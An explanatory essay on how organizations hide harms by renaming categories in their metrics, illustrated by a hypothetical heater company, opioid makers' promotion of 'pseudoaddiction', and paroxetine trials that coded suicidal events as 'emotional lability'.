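# How renaming harms inside metrics hides them from evaluators and regulators

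## What it means to rename a harm inside a metric

A metric is a number that an organization computes repeatedly to track something, such as injuries per thousand complaints, accounts per customer, or the share of users who return after a month. Drug companies, banks and social media platforms produce these numbers about themselves, and regulators and outside evaluators often have little other information. Every metric depends on categories. To count injuries, someone must first decide what an injury is, and then whether each complaint describes one.

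*Relabeling* means changing the name or definition of a category so that a harm no longer shows as a harm in the metric. The term applies whether or not anyone meant to hide the harm. It covers both an executive who wants a problem out of sight and a clerk who follows a badly written manual in good faith, because the published number is the same either way.

### From the event to the report

A hypothetical company sells portable heaters. Over a year, 1,000 customers complain, and 80 of them describe an injury, mostly burns. In one case, a heater tips over and burns someone's leg. The customer phones, and an agent types up the call. Those notes are the *source record*, the original description of an event before anyone has assigned it a category. A clerk reads the notes and picks a category from a menu. Software counts the records in each category, an analyst turns the count into a metric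 (80 out of 1,000, or 8%), and the company publishes it in its annual safety report.

Detail drops out at every step, and mostly that is fine, since nobody wants to read 1,000 sets of phone notes. The trouble with the category step is that a reader further along cannot tell that anything happened there. Suppose the clerks file only a quarter of the injuries as injuries, and never file anything else under that heading. Then:

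reported rate = true rate × share of injuries that clerks file as injuries

2% = 8% × 25%

A company that hurt only 20 customers, and whose clerks filed all 20 cases correctly, would also report 2% (2% × 100%). A reader who sees only the reported rate can't separate the share of customers hurt from the share of cases filed correctly. If the rate falls from 8% to 2% between reports, the heaters may have become safer, or the clerks may have received a new menu for filing cases. An accountant who checks the sums won't be able to tell which happened, because the sums are correct either way.

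### Four forms of relabeling

*Milder coding* means filing a harmful event under a less alarming category. The clerks put 60 of the 80 injuries under "discomfort during use", and the injury count drops to 20. The 60 cases are still in the table and the total is still 1,000, so a patient reader who notices the rise in discomfort cases still has a clue.

With a *narrow definition*, the company limits the harm category so strictly that most cases don't count. Say the manual now defines an injury as a burn that keeps the customer in hospital overnight. Six of the 80 cases qualify, and the company reports a rate of 0.6%. An auditor who compared the clerks' work with the manual would pass it, because the clerks made no mistakes. Printing the definition in a footnote helps only somewhat, because readers can see that it is strict but not that it excludes 74 burned customers.

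Some relabeling goes further and produces *harm counted as success*, in which harmful events raise a number that the organization reports as good performance. The heater company sends a free replacement to everyone it has injured, and its sales system logs each replacement as an order from a returning customer. Added to 500 ordinary repeat orders, the replacements bring the total to 580, which the company presents as customer loyalty. This form of relabeling is probably the most dangerous to leave in place, because more burns would improve the figure and a manager whose bonus depends on loyalty has no reason to investigate. The cross-sell ratio at the bank Wells Fargo, discussed in a later section, worked this way.

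With a *substituted goal*, a company judges a remedy by something other than whether it reduced the harm. The heater company fits next year's heaters with a switch that cuts the power when they tip over. It sells as many heaters as before and again receives 1,000 complaints, 80 of which describe injuries. It reports that 95% of buyers know about the switch and that most find it reassuring. Both statements are true, but neither shows whether the switch prevented burns. Even if the company prints the correct injury figure a few pages later, a reader would still think that the switch works.

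### Falsified counts and Goodhart's law

Renaming a harm is different from falsifying a count. A company that falsifies a count might record 80 injuries internally and publish 20, and anyone who gets the internal table can catch the lie by comparing the two numbers. If the company instead codes 60 of those injuries as something milder, the internal table and the published report both show 20, and an investigator has to go back to the phone notes to find the other 60.

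Relabeling also differs from Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI oversight in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. The idea is that once people know how others assess them, they start to pursue the metric and lose sight of the objective behind it. Programmers whose managers reward them by the line write long, repetitive code. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. In both cases, people changed their behavior to suit the metric without changing its definition.

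At the heater company, a manager who removed the helpline number from the box would create a Goodhart problem. Fewer injured customers would call, so the count would fall, though the definition of "injury" would stay the same. With relabeling, the same customers call, but the clerks classify their calls differently. Both problems often arise because a manager has a target for the injury rate. That manager can redesign the heater, hide the phone number or rewrite the menu, and rewriting the menu is by far the cheapest. Hospital records would expose either problem, but comparing this year's coding manual with last year's would expose only the relabeling.

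### Construct validity, jingle and jangle

Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term in a 1955 paper, with psychological tests in mind. An intelligence test produces a score, but nobody can observe intelligence directly to check that score. The heater company's 2% is precise but has poor construct validity, because it measures how often clerks choose one item on a menu. Injuries are easier to check than qualities like helpfulness or satisfaction, because a burn leaves evidence that outsiders can examine, while people can disagree about whether something was helpful or satisfying even with the whole record in front of them.

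Two older terms describe how names mislead people here. Wikipedia traces their history to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1904 criticized what is called the *jingle fallacy*, the assumption that two different things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Lee Kelley added the *jangle fallacy*, which takes one thing to be two because it has two names. His example was "achievement" and "intelligence", which educators treated as distinct although the evidence suggested a large overlap. *Overarching Principles for the Organization of Socioemotional Constructs*, a paper in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, still lists both fallacies among the obstacles to research on how people handle emotions and social situations.

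Milder coding relies on a jangle, where two names make one kind of event look like two. For example, a burn might be recorded as "discomfort during use." The word "pseudoaddiction" in opioid marketing, the subject of the next section, gave signs of addiction a second name in much the same way. A narrow definition creates a jingle when it is introduced partway through a series, because last year's injuries and this year's share a name but cover different events. A chart that compares the two years then shows a decline created by the change in definition.

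### What milder words do to a reader

Even when the milder category appears in the published table, its name alone may change what a reader thinks. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021, in *Cognition*) tested something close to this with 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements about what somebody had done, in which the researchers varied one term. For example, Emily worked either at "a meat processing plant" or at "a slaughterhouse".

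*Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021), a news article on the work, describes its four studies. In the first two, participants rated how much they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was strictly speaking a lie. In the third, participants rated how trustworthy, moral and deserving of criticism the speaker was. In the fourth, everyone rated their agreement with the action, but some participants received factual details of the event along with the statement, while others received only the statement.

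The milder term made people judge the action more favorably. Participants rated both wordings as largely truthful and distinct from lies, and rated the speakers as more trustworthy and moral than liars. The truthfulness ratings are stronger evidence that the wording did not look deceitful, since being more trustworthy than a liar is a low bar. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022), in a conference summary under the same title, report that a more detailed description reduced the influence of the wording but did not eliminate it. Walker's dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), extends the work to eight experiments with 4,828 participants and also concludes that wording is more persuasive when details are lacking.

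One could object that "slaughterhouse" and "meat processing plant" are not quite synonyms, so participants were reasonably picturing two different workplaces. Experiments described by Ohio University (2019) partly address this objection. Across five studies, both liberals and conservatives responded more negatively to "torture" than to "enhanced interrogation", even when the accompanying descriptions were identical.

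A small experiment from September 2026 gives a sense of how large such effects are. Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026), in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, had 38 people rate short scenarios from 0 (no violation) to 5 (severe violation). The violations averaged 4.09 with blunt wording and 3.61 with euphemisms, while harmless versions of the same scenarios averaged 0.74. The euphemisms lowered the ratings by about half a point, but readers still thought that something bad had happened. Even that half point may overstate the effect of the wording, because one of the word pairs was "to lie" and "to conceal", and concealing something is arguably a lesser act than lying about it.

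In *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, Stanley and Neck (2025) ran studies on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants in total. Euphemistic labels made the wrongdoing seem less severe and reduced participants' wish to punish it. Explicitly translating the euphemisms back into plain terms weakened this effect but did not eliminate it.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a regulator reading a safety report. The regulator usually sees a category name and a count with no description of any event, which is when wording most influenced Walker's participants. But those participants were reading about fictional people and knew nothing about the speaker's interests, a limit Walker concedes, while a regulator knows who wrote the report. In any case, an impression softened by half a point on a severity scale is a smaller problem than an injury count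 that falls from 80 to 20.

The wording may matter more to the people inside the organization who write the menu and choose from it. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, called the use of sanitized language *euphemistic labeling*, which makes harmful conduct respectable and lowers people's sense of personal responsibility for it. One of Bandura's examples is the nuclear power industry, which called an explosion an "energetic disassembly" and a reactor accident a "normal aberration".

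Renaming a harm does not require anyone to lie. *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* applies Bandura's account to hospital wards, where "observation" has a legitimate clinical meaning but patients have described constant supervision as profoundly coercive. The paper adds that this mismatch does not establish that staff meant to obscure anything.

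### Telling honest reclassification from relabeling

Organizations often have good reasons to change a category. Perhaps the heater company rereads its 80 injury files and finds that ten describe only scorched carpets. Removing those ten lowers the count to 70 and makes it more accurate. A falling harm count therefore proves nothing by itself, and a skeptical reader has to ask about more than the count.

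One way to judge a change to a harm category is to check whether the company set the rule before it knew the results. A rule written in January cannot favor particular complaints that arrive in June. The US Food and Drug Administration applies this idea to medical devices that use AI. According to Issues in Science and Technology, companies submit a plan that specifies in advance what they will modify and how they will validate the modification. That plan governs changes to a device, so it is only a model for changes to a harm category. Setting the rule early is also not enough, because a company that already knows its heaters burn people can write a rule in January that counts only burns requiring an overnight hospital stay.

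Readers can judge a change in definition if the company still publishes the old series, printing 6 injuries under the new definition next to 80 under the old one. This takes very little extra work, since the clerks already have the records. If the company publishes only the 6, it looks as though the heaters became safer, when only the definition changed.

Evaluators can also check whether the changes ever raise the harm count. A sincere review of the heater categories would remove the scorched carpets, but it might also add 15 cases of smoke inhalation that the old rule missed, bringing the total to 85. A single honest revision can lower the count, but a long run of reductions is harder to explain. If we crudely assume that an honest revision is as likely to raise the count as to lower it, five reductions in a row would happen about 3% of the time.

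The most important question is whether outsiders can redo the classification from the source records, because only this checks how the records were categorized. The strictest version is *blind recoding*, in which outsiders classify the records again without seeing the original labels or knowing whose product the records describe. If they find 78 injuries in the 1,000 sets of phone notes where the company reported 20, the company's count is hard to defend. This works only if the company kept the notes and the notes are accurate. If the agent on the phone typed "customer reports discomfort" when the customer had said "burned my leg", the outsiders will repeat the milder description because it is all they have.

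## Signs of addiction renamed "pseudoaddiction" in opioid marketing

Opioids are strong painkillers, such as morphine and oxycodone, that can cause addiction. Doctors who prescribe them watch for warning signs, such as a patient who asks for the next dose early, requests a drug by name or complains more and more insistently. But a patient whose dose is too low may do the same things, and this is called "pseudoaddiction". The term started as a fair description of one hospital patient. Opioid manufacturers later taught it to doctors, patients and their own sales staff and presented a larger dose as the remedy, so signs of addiction became a reason to prescribe more.

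### One patient in 1989

The term comes from Weissman and Haddox's *Opioid pseudoaddiction* (1989), a report on a 17-year-old with leukemia. Walther Global Palliative Care's defense of the paper, *I see little wrong with the term "pseudoaddiction"*, quotes the case. The patient had no history of drug or alcohol abuse. Several days into a hospital stay, he developed constant chest pain directly over a new patch of lung infection. His doctors ordered 5 mg of intravenous morphine every four to six hours, as needed, and he kept asking for more before the next dose was due. After a week he was complaining of various aches and requesting meperidine, another opioid, for chills the staff could not explain. The staff wrote in his chart that he was becoming addicted and asked the hospital's cancer pain team what to do.

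The pain team told the staff that the patient's pneumonia was painful and that his doses were too weak and too far apart. It had the staff act out how they would behave if they got too little pain medicine and had no other source. On the team's advice, the doctors told the patient they believed him, put him on a strong oral opioid at fixed times and reviewed the dose every eight hours. His pain was under control within a day. Within several more days, as the pneumonia cleared, he needed far less of the drug.

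Weissman and Haddox described three phases of pseudoaddiction. First, the patient gets too little pain relief. He then demands more and changes his behavior to convince others that the pain is severe. Finally, he and the staff stop trusting each other. Their remedy was to restore trust and give adequate painkillers on time. They called the syndrome "iatrogenic", meaning caused by medical treatment. Greene and Chambers (2015) point out in *Pseudoaddiction* that this reversed the word's usual sense, because the harm came from withholding a drug.

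Two facts besides this patient's behavior suggested that he was not addicted. He had a visible infection, and his need for opioids fell when it cleared. Most people with chronic back pain have neither kind of evidence to show a doctor.

### A rule for leaving symptoms out

Later researchers turned the idea of pseudoaddiction into a rule for deciding which symptoms count toward a diagnosis of substance dependence. For *Pain management and symptoms of substance dependence* (2003), Elander, Lusher and colleagues interviewed people in London with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes repeated attacks of severe pain. They used the criteria for substance dependence in DSM-IV, then the current edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A diagnosis required three of seven criteria, including withdrawal symptoms and taking more of a drug than intended.

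The researchers classified every symptom as pain-related or non-pain-related. Taking extra painkillers to control pain was pain-related, while taking them for their effect on mood was not. Pain-related symptoms made up 88% of the total. When the researchers counted all symptoms, 31% of the patients met the criteria for dependence. Only 2% of the same patients, with the same drug use, met them when the researchers counted just the non-pain-related symptoms. McCullough (2006), in *What is the rate of opioid dependence*, gives the sample size as 51, so these percentages correspond to about 16 people and one person.

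The people who sorted the symptoms mostly agreed. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.67 to 0.88. This is good evidence that trained people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the rule is right, since people can also agree when they apply a bad rule. Whether 31% or 2% is closer to the truth depends on whether being motivated by pain really rules out addiction.

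*Analgesic addiction and pseudoaddiction in painful chronic illness*, a later paper by Lusher, Elander and colleagues from the same group, found that addiction and pseudoaddiction looked superficially alike and that even the symptoms of addiction had begun in patients' experience of pain. If addiction can begin that way, a rule that sets aside pain-related symptoms will miss some early cases.

Elander and colleagues at least published both counts, 31% and 2%, as an honest reclassification requires, but readers can still overlook one. McCullough, a medical student who summarized the evidence for emergency doctors, listed the 31% in a table but cited the same study for the conclusion that dependence is no more common in sickle cell patients than in the general population, which fits only the 2%. The *PHEDRE trial protocol*, written by researchers in France for a survey of sickle cell patients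 under 26, adopts the same rule and treats symptoms that occur only during pain as pseudoaddiction.

### What 224 articles rested on

Greene and Chambers searched Medline, a large index of medical journals, in November 2013 and found 224 articles on pseudoaddiction. None had tried to test whether it exists as a condition distinct from addiction, although 33 were studies with original data. Most of the articles (206) repeated the idea as accepted fact, and the other 18 added some argument. Twelve supported the concept, including the sickle cell papers, which applied the rule and took its validity for granted. Four rejected it, and two treated it as a social judgment about which patients deserve opioids.

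Even supporters conceded that the evidence was thin. An article in Psychiatric Times that recommends the concept to clinicians could name only one large study, a conference abstract from 2001. The researchers identified 316 problem opioid patients in a population of 500,000 and judged that most appeared to be pseudoaddicts.

Four of the 12 favorable articles disclosed funding from drug companies, and none of the six doubtful ones did. This difference could be due to chance. If the four funded papers were distributed at random among the 18, all four would be among the 12 favorable ones about 16% of the time. Across all 224 articles, 22 disclosed industry support, and nine of those named Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. The 1989 paper disclosed no industry support.

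Disclosures probably understate the industry's involvement. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) found that experts who wrote influential papers on opioids had also consulted for or advised opioid companies, and that some of these ties were missing from the published disclosures. The citations are more troubling than the funding, because more than 200 articles repeated a diagnosis that nobody had tested and that was based on one teenager with pneumonia.

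### How companies taught the term

Much of what outsiders know about the marketing comes from millions of internal documents that lawsuits made public. Two universities keep them in the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, whose guide *Teva and Allergan Documents* describes how Cephalon used the term "pseudoaddiction". Cephalon, which Teva later acquired, sold the fentanyl products Actiq and Fentora.

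In December 2005 Cephalon had a pamphlet for patients, *Making Pain Talk Painless*, that defined pseudoaddiction alongside addiction, tolerance and physical dependence. In 2007 a communications agency drafted answers about pseudoaddiction for doctors who spoke on the company's behalf, with one set for other prescribers and one for patients. Actiq sales staff had to define the term in a 2008 quiz. In April 2008, the company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a further approval of Fentora, and the application's file on managing the drug's risks included the text of a brochure about pseudoaddiction. According to the brochure, a patient's attempts to get adequate pain relief "are not signs of addiction or abuse". Weissman and Haddox had argued that one patient's requests were not signs of addiction, but the brochure made the claim about patients in general.

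The 2005 pamphlet also defined "pseudotolerance". Tolerance means that the body has adapted to a drug, so the same dose does less. In pseudotolerance, the patient needs a higher dose because the disease has progressed or a new one has appeared. This can happen, but the archive's guide notes that doctors do not widely use the word. Together, the two terms gave an innocent explanation for a patient who demanded a higher dose and for one who soon needed another increase.

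Kaspari and colleagues list related terms that the industry created or redefined to promote opioids. These include "breakthrough pain", a flare of pain in someone who already takes opioids regularly, and "opiophobia", which describes a doctor's caution as irrational fear.

A Purdue sales representative named Panara recalled learning the term in training, being taught that the cure was a higher dose, and having no studies to show doctors. Panara's account comes from a CBS interview that appears in Slate Star Codex's *Against Against Pseudoaddiction*, a psychiatrist's blog post. The Massachusetts Attorney General's complaint in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* quotes a 2009 prescribing guide, funded and distributed by Purdue, that gave doctors the same idea: "behaviors that suggest abuse may only reflect a patient's attempt to feel normal". The complaint also alleges that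 Purdue judged its representatives by the prescriptions they generated and paid bonuses to those with the most. If so, a patient who showed signs of addiction and stayed on the drug improved a salesperson's results, and Purdue came close to counting harm as success.

The evidence on Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's pharmaceutical business, is more limited. US Senator Maggie Hassan told Janssen executive Jennifer Taubert that the company had promoted the concept of pseudoaddiction on *Let's Talk Pain*, a website it approved and funded. Taubert claimed not to know the term. Queen's University (2024) summarizes an investigation by Sergio Sismondo and Maud Bernisson in the medical journal BMJ. They read nearly 900 contracts of another manufacturer, Mallinckrodt, and describe a similar effort at Mallinckrodt to recast dependence as pseudoaddiction through paid physicians, journal articles and courses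 for doctors.

The idea also spread to organizations with nothing to sell. Gupta and colleagues searched the archive for 15 scientific papers that companies had used to support five misleading claims, and found 3,666 documents that cited them. One was a 2014 set of recommendations from a network of clinicians who treat homeless people. It advised doctors to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing a substance use disorder, and cited Weissman and Haddox. Advice like this makes addiction the diagnosis that has to be proved, so a doctor who follows it will record fewer cases, though it is unknown how many fewer. Gupta and colleagues did not measure the effect on prescribing, and their search did not cover the documents from Purdue's settlement, because the company's bankruptcy was still unresolved.

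### The case for the concept

Slate Star Codex argues that doctors coined the term "pseudoaddiction", which critics sometimes attribute to drug companies, because other doctors kept mistaking undertreated pain for addiction. The post says this mistake is still common. In one of its cases, a surgeon prescribed an elderly woman a painkiller every six hours after surgery, but each dose lasted four. During one of the two-hour gaps, she said she wished she were dead. The surgeon called in a psychiatrist, who advised a dose every four hours, but the surgeon refused, saying that one can't negotiate with addicts. In another case, a hospital took a 70-year-old former miner off the opioids he had used successfully for 30 years, because his demands for them looked like addiction. He later shot himself in the chest. He survived, found a new doctor and did well on his old dose.

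The most persuasive examples involve drugs that are not addictive. A diabetic man who had run out of insulin called his doctor repeatedly and had to threaten a lawsuit before he got more. A man with depression demanded the return of a drug that had worked for ten years, and his new psychiatrist diagnosed a personality disorder. Both men showed typical "drug-seeking" behavior for drugs they could not have been addicted to. These are anecdotes, some of them altered or merged for privacy, but even a few prove that the behavior alone cannot establish addiction.

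There is some systematic evidence too. In *Understanding the causes of problematic pain management in sickle cell disease*, Elander, Lusher and colleagues looked at what predicted disputes with hospital staff and other behavior that made staff suspicious. Each additional pain-related symptom more than doubled the odds, while symptoms unrelated to pain had no independent effect. The first result supports the idea that staff mistake pain for addiction. The second is less informative because the study again had only 51 patients, and if few of their symptoms were unrelated to pain, an effect would have been hard to detect.

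So the 1989 paper made a legitimate correction, as the heater company in the previous section did when it removed scorched carpets from its injury files. Walther Global Palliative Care correctly adds that misuse of a concept does not make it invalid. Slate Star Codex mocks the demand for empirical proof, arguing that nobody needs a clinical trial to know that people in pain ask for painkillers. Greene and Chambers do not dispute that, but they object to a diagnosis that doctors have no reliable way to make and on which the marketing depended.

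### Why a higher dose cannot settle the question

Supporters proposed a way to distinguish pseudoaddiction from addiction. Psychiatric Times defines pseudoaddiction as suspicious behavior that stops once the doctor raises the dose and the pain improves. It describes the two conditions as almost impossible to tell apart, because both kinds of patient behave alike, and recommends that doctors provide more medication and watch what happens.

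But, as Greene and Chambers explain, addicted people also stop seeking a drug when they get it, at least for a while. Methadone programs rely on this effect to treat opioid addiction with a regular supply of another opioid. Asking about pain does not help much, because withdrawal is painful and another dose relieves it. An addicted patient can therefore sincerely report that the pain was bad and that the extra opioid relieved it.

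Some invented numbers show how little a doctor learns. Suppose that a given patient is equally likely to be undertreated or addicted, and that a higher dose ends the behavior in 90% of undertreated patients and 85% of addicted ones. The doctor raises the dose and the behavior ends. Then:

probability that the patient was undertreated = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 51%

The doctor started at 50%, and the patient now takes more of an addictive drug. If the behavior had continued, the doctor could have decided that the dose was still too low, and so could have kept the "pseudoaddiction" label either way.

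The test also assumes that each patient has one condition or the other, when many have both. Estimates of addiction among people who take opioids for chronic pain range from 0 to 50% in one review that Greene and Chambers cite. In another study they cite, about 35% of patients on long-term opioid therapy had met the criteria for an opioid use disorder at some point in their lives. Long-term use may also make people more sensitive to pain, so raising the dose could worsen the pain it was meant to treat. Greene and Chambers allow that the concept is safer in severe short-term pain with a visible cause, like the pneumonia in the 1989 case, but they ask what "pseudoaddiction" adds to the word "pain" in such cases.

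### Current guidance and the national count

Recent papers are mostly critical of the term. Gupta and colleagues call pseudoaddiction a fictitious disease. Kaspari and colleagues argue that it and similar terms created a false evidence base for long-term opioid use, and that the words "tolerance" and "dependence" also disguised the early stages of addiction. Some former advocates have also backed away from it. Greene and Chambers quote a 2011 paper by Steven Passik and colleagues saying that the concept's use had "expanded beyond the scope initially intended".

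DSM-5, which replaced DSM-IV, still makes a limited allowance for patients in treatment. When someone takes opioids as prescribed, clinicians leave out two of the 11 criteria for opioid use disorder, tolerance and withdrawal, because both are normal bodily responses. Han, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Prescription Opioid Use Disorder Among Adults Reporting Prescription Opioid Use*, measured the effect of this exclusion in a 2021 US survey. Among adults who used prescription opioids and reported no misuse, 4.9% had an opioid use disorder under the official rule, compared with 7.0% when all 11 criteria were counted. The exclusion lowered the rate by about 30%. In the London study, which covered a different population, setting aside every pain-related symptom lowered the rate by more than 90%.

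Han and colleagues recommend that doctors screen for and treat opioid use disorder in everyone who takes prescription opioids, whether or not they report misuse, and address the underlying pain as well. They say this is consistent with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2022 prescribing guideline. A doctor who follows this advice does not have to decide whether a patient has pain or an addiction before treating either.

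Their paper also describes a narrow definition in the national statistics. Before 2021, the government's drug use survey asked about symptoms of prescription opioid use disorder only if a respondent reported misuse, meaning use in a way a doctor had not directed. In 2021 it asked everyone who had used prescription opioids about these symptoms. An estimated 4.8 million adults had the disorder, and 3.0 million of them reported no misuse, so the old questionnaire would have missed 62% of the cases. Most of these were mild, but they included more than a third of the adults with moderate or severe disorder.

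Kolodny and Bohler, in *The Opioid Industry's Legacy*, blame the industry for the gap. They argue that the survey's designers had accepted the industry's message that patients who follow their prescriptions almost never become addicted. Both have taken fees for work on litigation against opioid companies, and they offer no direct evidence of how the designers decided. Han and colleagues say only that the old questions reflected a common belief that the disorder mainly affects people who misuse opioids. Kolodny and Bohler also write that the number of cases more than tripled from the 2019 estimate, but that comparison is unreliable because the survey's diagnostic criteria and other methods changed in the same period. The 62% figure avoids this problem because it comes from a single year's answers.

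## Suicidal events coded as "emotional lability" in antidepressant trials

In trials of the SSRI antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil in the United States), the manufacturer coded suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts as "emotional lability", a phrase that ordinarily describes quick changes of mood and gives readers no reason to think of suicide. An FDA reviewer noticed the category, and the agency eventually commissioned a blind recoding of possible suicidal events from trials of nine antidepressants. This showed that some suicidal events had been labeled as something else and that some events labeled suicidal were not.

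### From a doctor's words to a preferred term

An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it. The trial doctor usually asks a vague question, such as whether the patient has felt different since the last visit, and writes down the answer, which is called the *verbatim term*. A coder at the drug company looks it up in a dictionary and assigns a standard *preferred term*, which is what the safety tables count. Each preferred term belongs to a body system, such as the digestive or nervous system.

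Coding is meant to group similar events even when people describe them differently, according to an FDA memo by Laughren (2004), *Background Comments for February 2, 2004 Meeting of Psychopharmacological Drugs Advisory Committee*. Without it, "threw up", "was sick" and "vomiting" would take up three rows, and one common side effect could look like three rare ones.

How an adverse event is classified depends heavily on the coding dictionary. SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), used ADECS, while most companies and regulators now use an international dictionary, MedDRA. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) compared the two. The company's coders changed "sore throat" to "pharyngitis", an inflammation, which counts as a respiratory problem. But in someone taking an SSRI, a sore throat can also come from a muscle reaction to the drug, which is a nervous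 system problem. A coder using MedDRA leaves "sore throat" as it is. MedDRA also has terms for suicidal thoughts and attempted suicide, which the company's coders recorded as "emotional lability".

GSK's *Appendix VII*, a collection of case records, shows the verbatim term and the preferred term for each patient. In April 1993, a 22-year-old woman in a trial for obsessive-compulsive disorder took someone else's painkillers and cut her wrist. She had been on paroxetine for about six weeks and had no recorded history of suicidal thoughts. Her record lists "Suicidal gesture" as the verbatim term and "Emotional lability" as the preferred term. In another case, a 51-year-old woman's doctor wrote "Suicide Attempt" and judged it related to paroxetine. GSK also coded that event as "Emotional Lability".

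Coders gave the same code to patients on placebo, including one whose verbatim term was "Suicide attempt by drugs", so these cases show no sign that coders favored the drug. But even if they coded both groups fairly, a table with a row for emotional lability and none for suicide attempts cannot show that attempts were more common on the drug.

The preferred term also could not be used to find these patients again. *Clinical features of patients with treatment emergent suicidal behavior following Paroxetine* (Kraus, 2015) describes a search of 57 adult trials with nearly 15,000 patients. The search involved looking for telling words in the adverse event terms, reading the narrative of every serious event and checking the comment fields on patients' case forms.

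### How the FDA came across the category

From 1997, US law gave drug companies extra marketing exclusivity if they tested their drugs in children as the FDA requested, whether or not the results were favorable. The FDA therefore received pediatric data on a series of antidepressants, and its reviews over several years did not, overall, suggest that the drugs made children suicidal.

The reviewer who handled Paxil, however, noticed that "emotional lability" combined events suggesting suicidality (suicidal thoughts or behavior) with other kinds of event. Laughren, who led the FDA's psychiatric drugs team, writes that the agency asked GSK to separate out the suicidality events. GSK did so in a report sent first to British regulators and then, on May 22, 2003, to the FDA.

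Psychiatric News reports that in one trial, Study 329, six of the 93 patients on paroxetine had a possibly suicide-related event, compared with one of 88 on placebo. Five patients on paroxetine had attempted suicide, compared with none on placebo. In two other paroxetine trials, the rates on drug and placebo were nearly equal. GSK produced these figures by re-sorting events it already had, without running a new trial. British regulators quickly advised against using paroxetine for depression in anyone under 18, and the FDA recommended the same while it continued its review.

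### Study 329 as published and as recounted

Study 329 enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression at 12 centers in the United States and Canada. They took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective.

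SmithKline Beecham used the article as marketing material. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a paper on ghostwriting in medicine, reports that a communications company drafted it and that SmithKline Beecham sent it to doctors already prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use the FDA had never approved. The named authors deny that the article was ghostwritten, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). *Sharing Individual Participant Data* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal charges and allegations, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article.

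Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the trial from GSK's records. They coded the doctors' verbatim terms with MedDRA before adding the drug names. They also obtained the case forms, about 77,000 pages, which they could read only through a slow remote connection. They checked the forms of 93 patients, most of whom had dropped out. The table gives the number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior in each account.

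| Account | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Le Noury and colleagues | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The last row includes one "possible" case each for imipramine and placebo. If paroxetine had no effect, chance alone would produce a paroxetine-to-placebo split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 2 only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that every count is accurate. Le Noury and colleagues deliberately ran no such tests on harms.

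The name "emotional lability" explains only part of the increase from 5 to 11. The company's report used the same dictionary and still listed seven cases. Le Noury and colleagues also counted events that occurred while patients were tapering off the drug, and they acknowledge that handling the taper or three debatable cases differently would change the totals. Some events had never reached the coders. The reanalysis found 159 adverse events in the case forms of 31 paroxetine patients, while the company's listings had 136, and about half of the missing events were psychiatric.

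Grouping the psychiatric harms with common complaints disguised them further. The 2001 article had no psychiatric category and reported such events under "nervous system", together with headaches and dizziness. The category had 115 events on paroxetine, less than twice the 65 on placebo. But headaches and dizziness made up 54 of the events on paroxetine and 50 of those on placebo. Without them, paroxetine had 61 events, about four times the 15 on placebo.

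Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and was well short of the 4 points that the company had defined as clinically meaningful in its protocol.

Le Noury and colleagues were not neutral outsiders. One of them, David Healy, has testified for plaintiffs in cases against GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm paid another, Jon Jureidini, to analyze documents for a class action over Study 329. Their coders could not see which drug a patient had taken, but they knew the trial was GSK's. The team published its data and its reasoning on each suicidal case, so others can repeat the work. GSK maintained that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of its authors.

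The journal has not retracted the article. It attached an expression of concern in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 without ruling on the science. The journal's review was still open at that point.

### Why the companies could not do the recount

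In July 2003 the FDA asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to search their pediatric trials as GSK had done. The companies were to search the verbatim terms for 15 text fragments, such as "suic", "overdos" and "cut", and could drop obvious false hits, such as the "gas" in "gastrointestinal". They were then to pick out the suicide attempts.

Laughren lists the reasons the answers were not comparable. Most companies excluded everything coded as an accidental injury without looking further, and one of the excluded cases was a child who had stabbed himself in the neck with a pencil during a test. At least one company selected some cases while knowing which patients had taken the drug. For one drug, the FDA's own rough reading of the data showed a strong sign of risk, while the company's analysis showed a weak one.

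Other errors exaggerated the harm. One company recorded a girl slapping herself in the face as a suicide attempt. Some companies labeled nearly everything they found as an attempt, including minor injuries with no indication that the child wanted to die.

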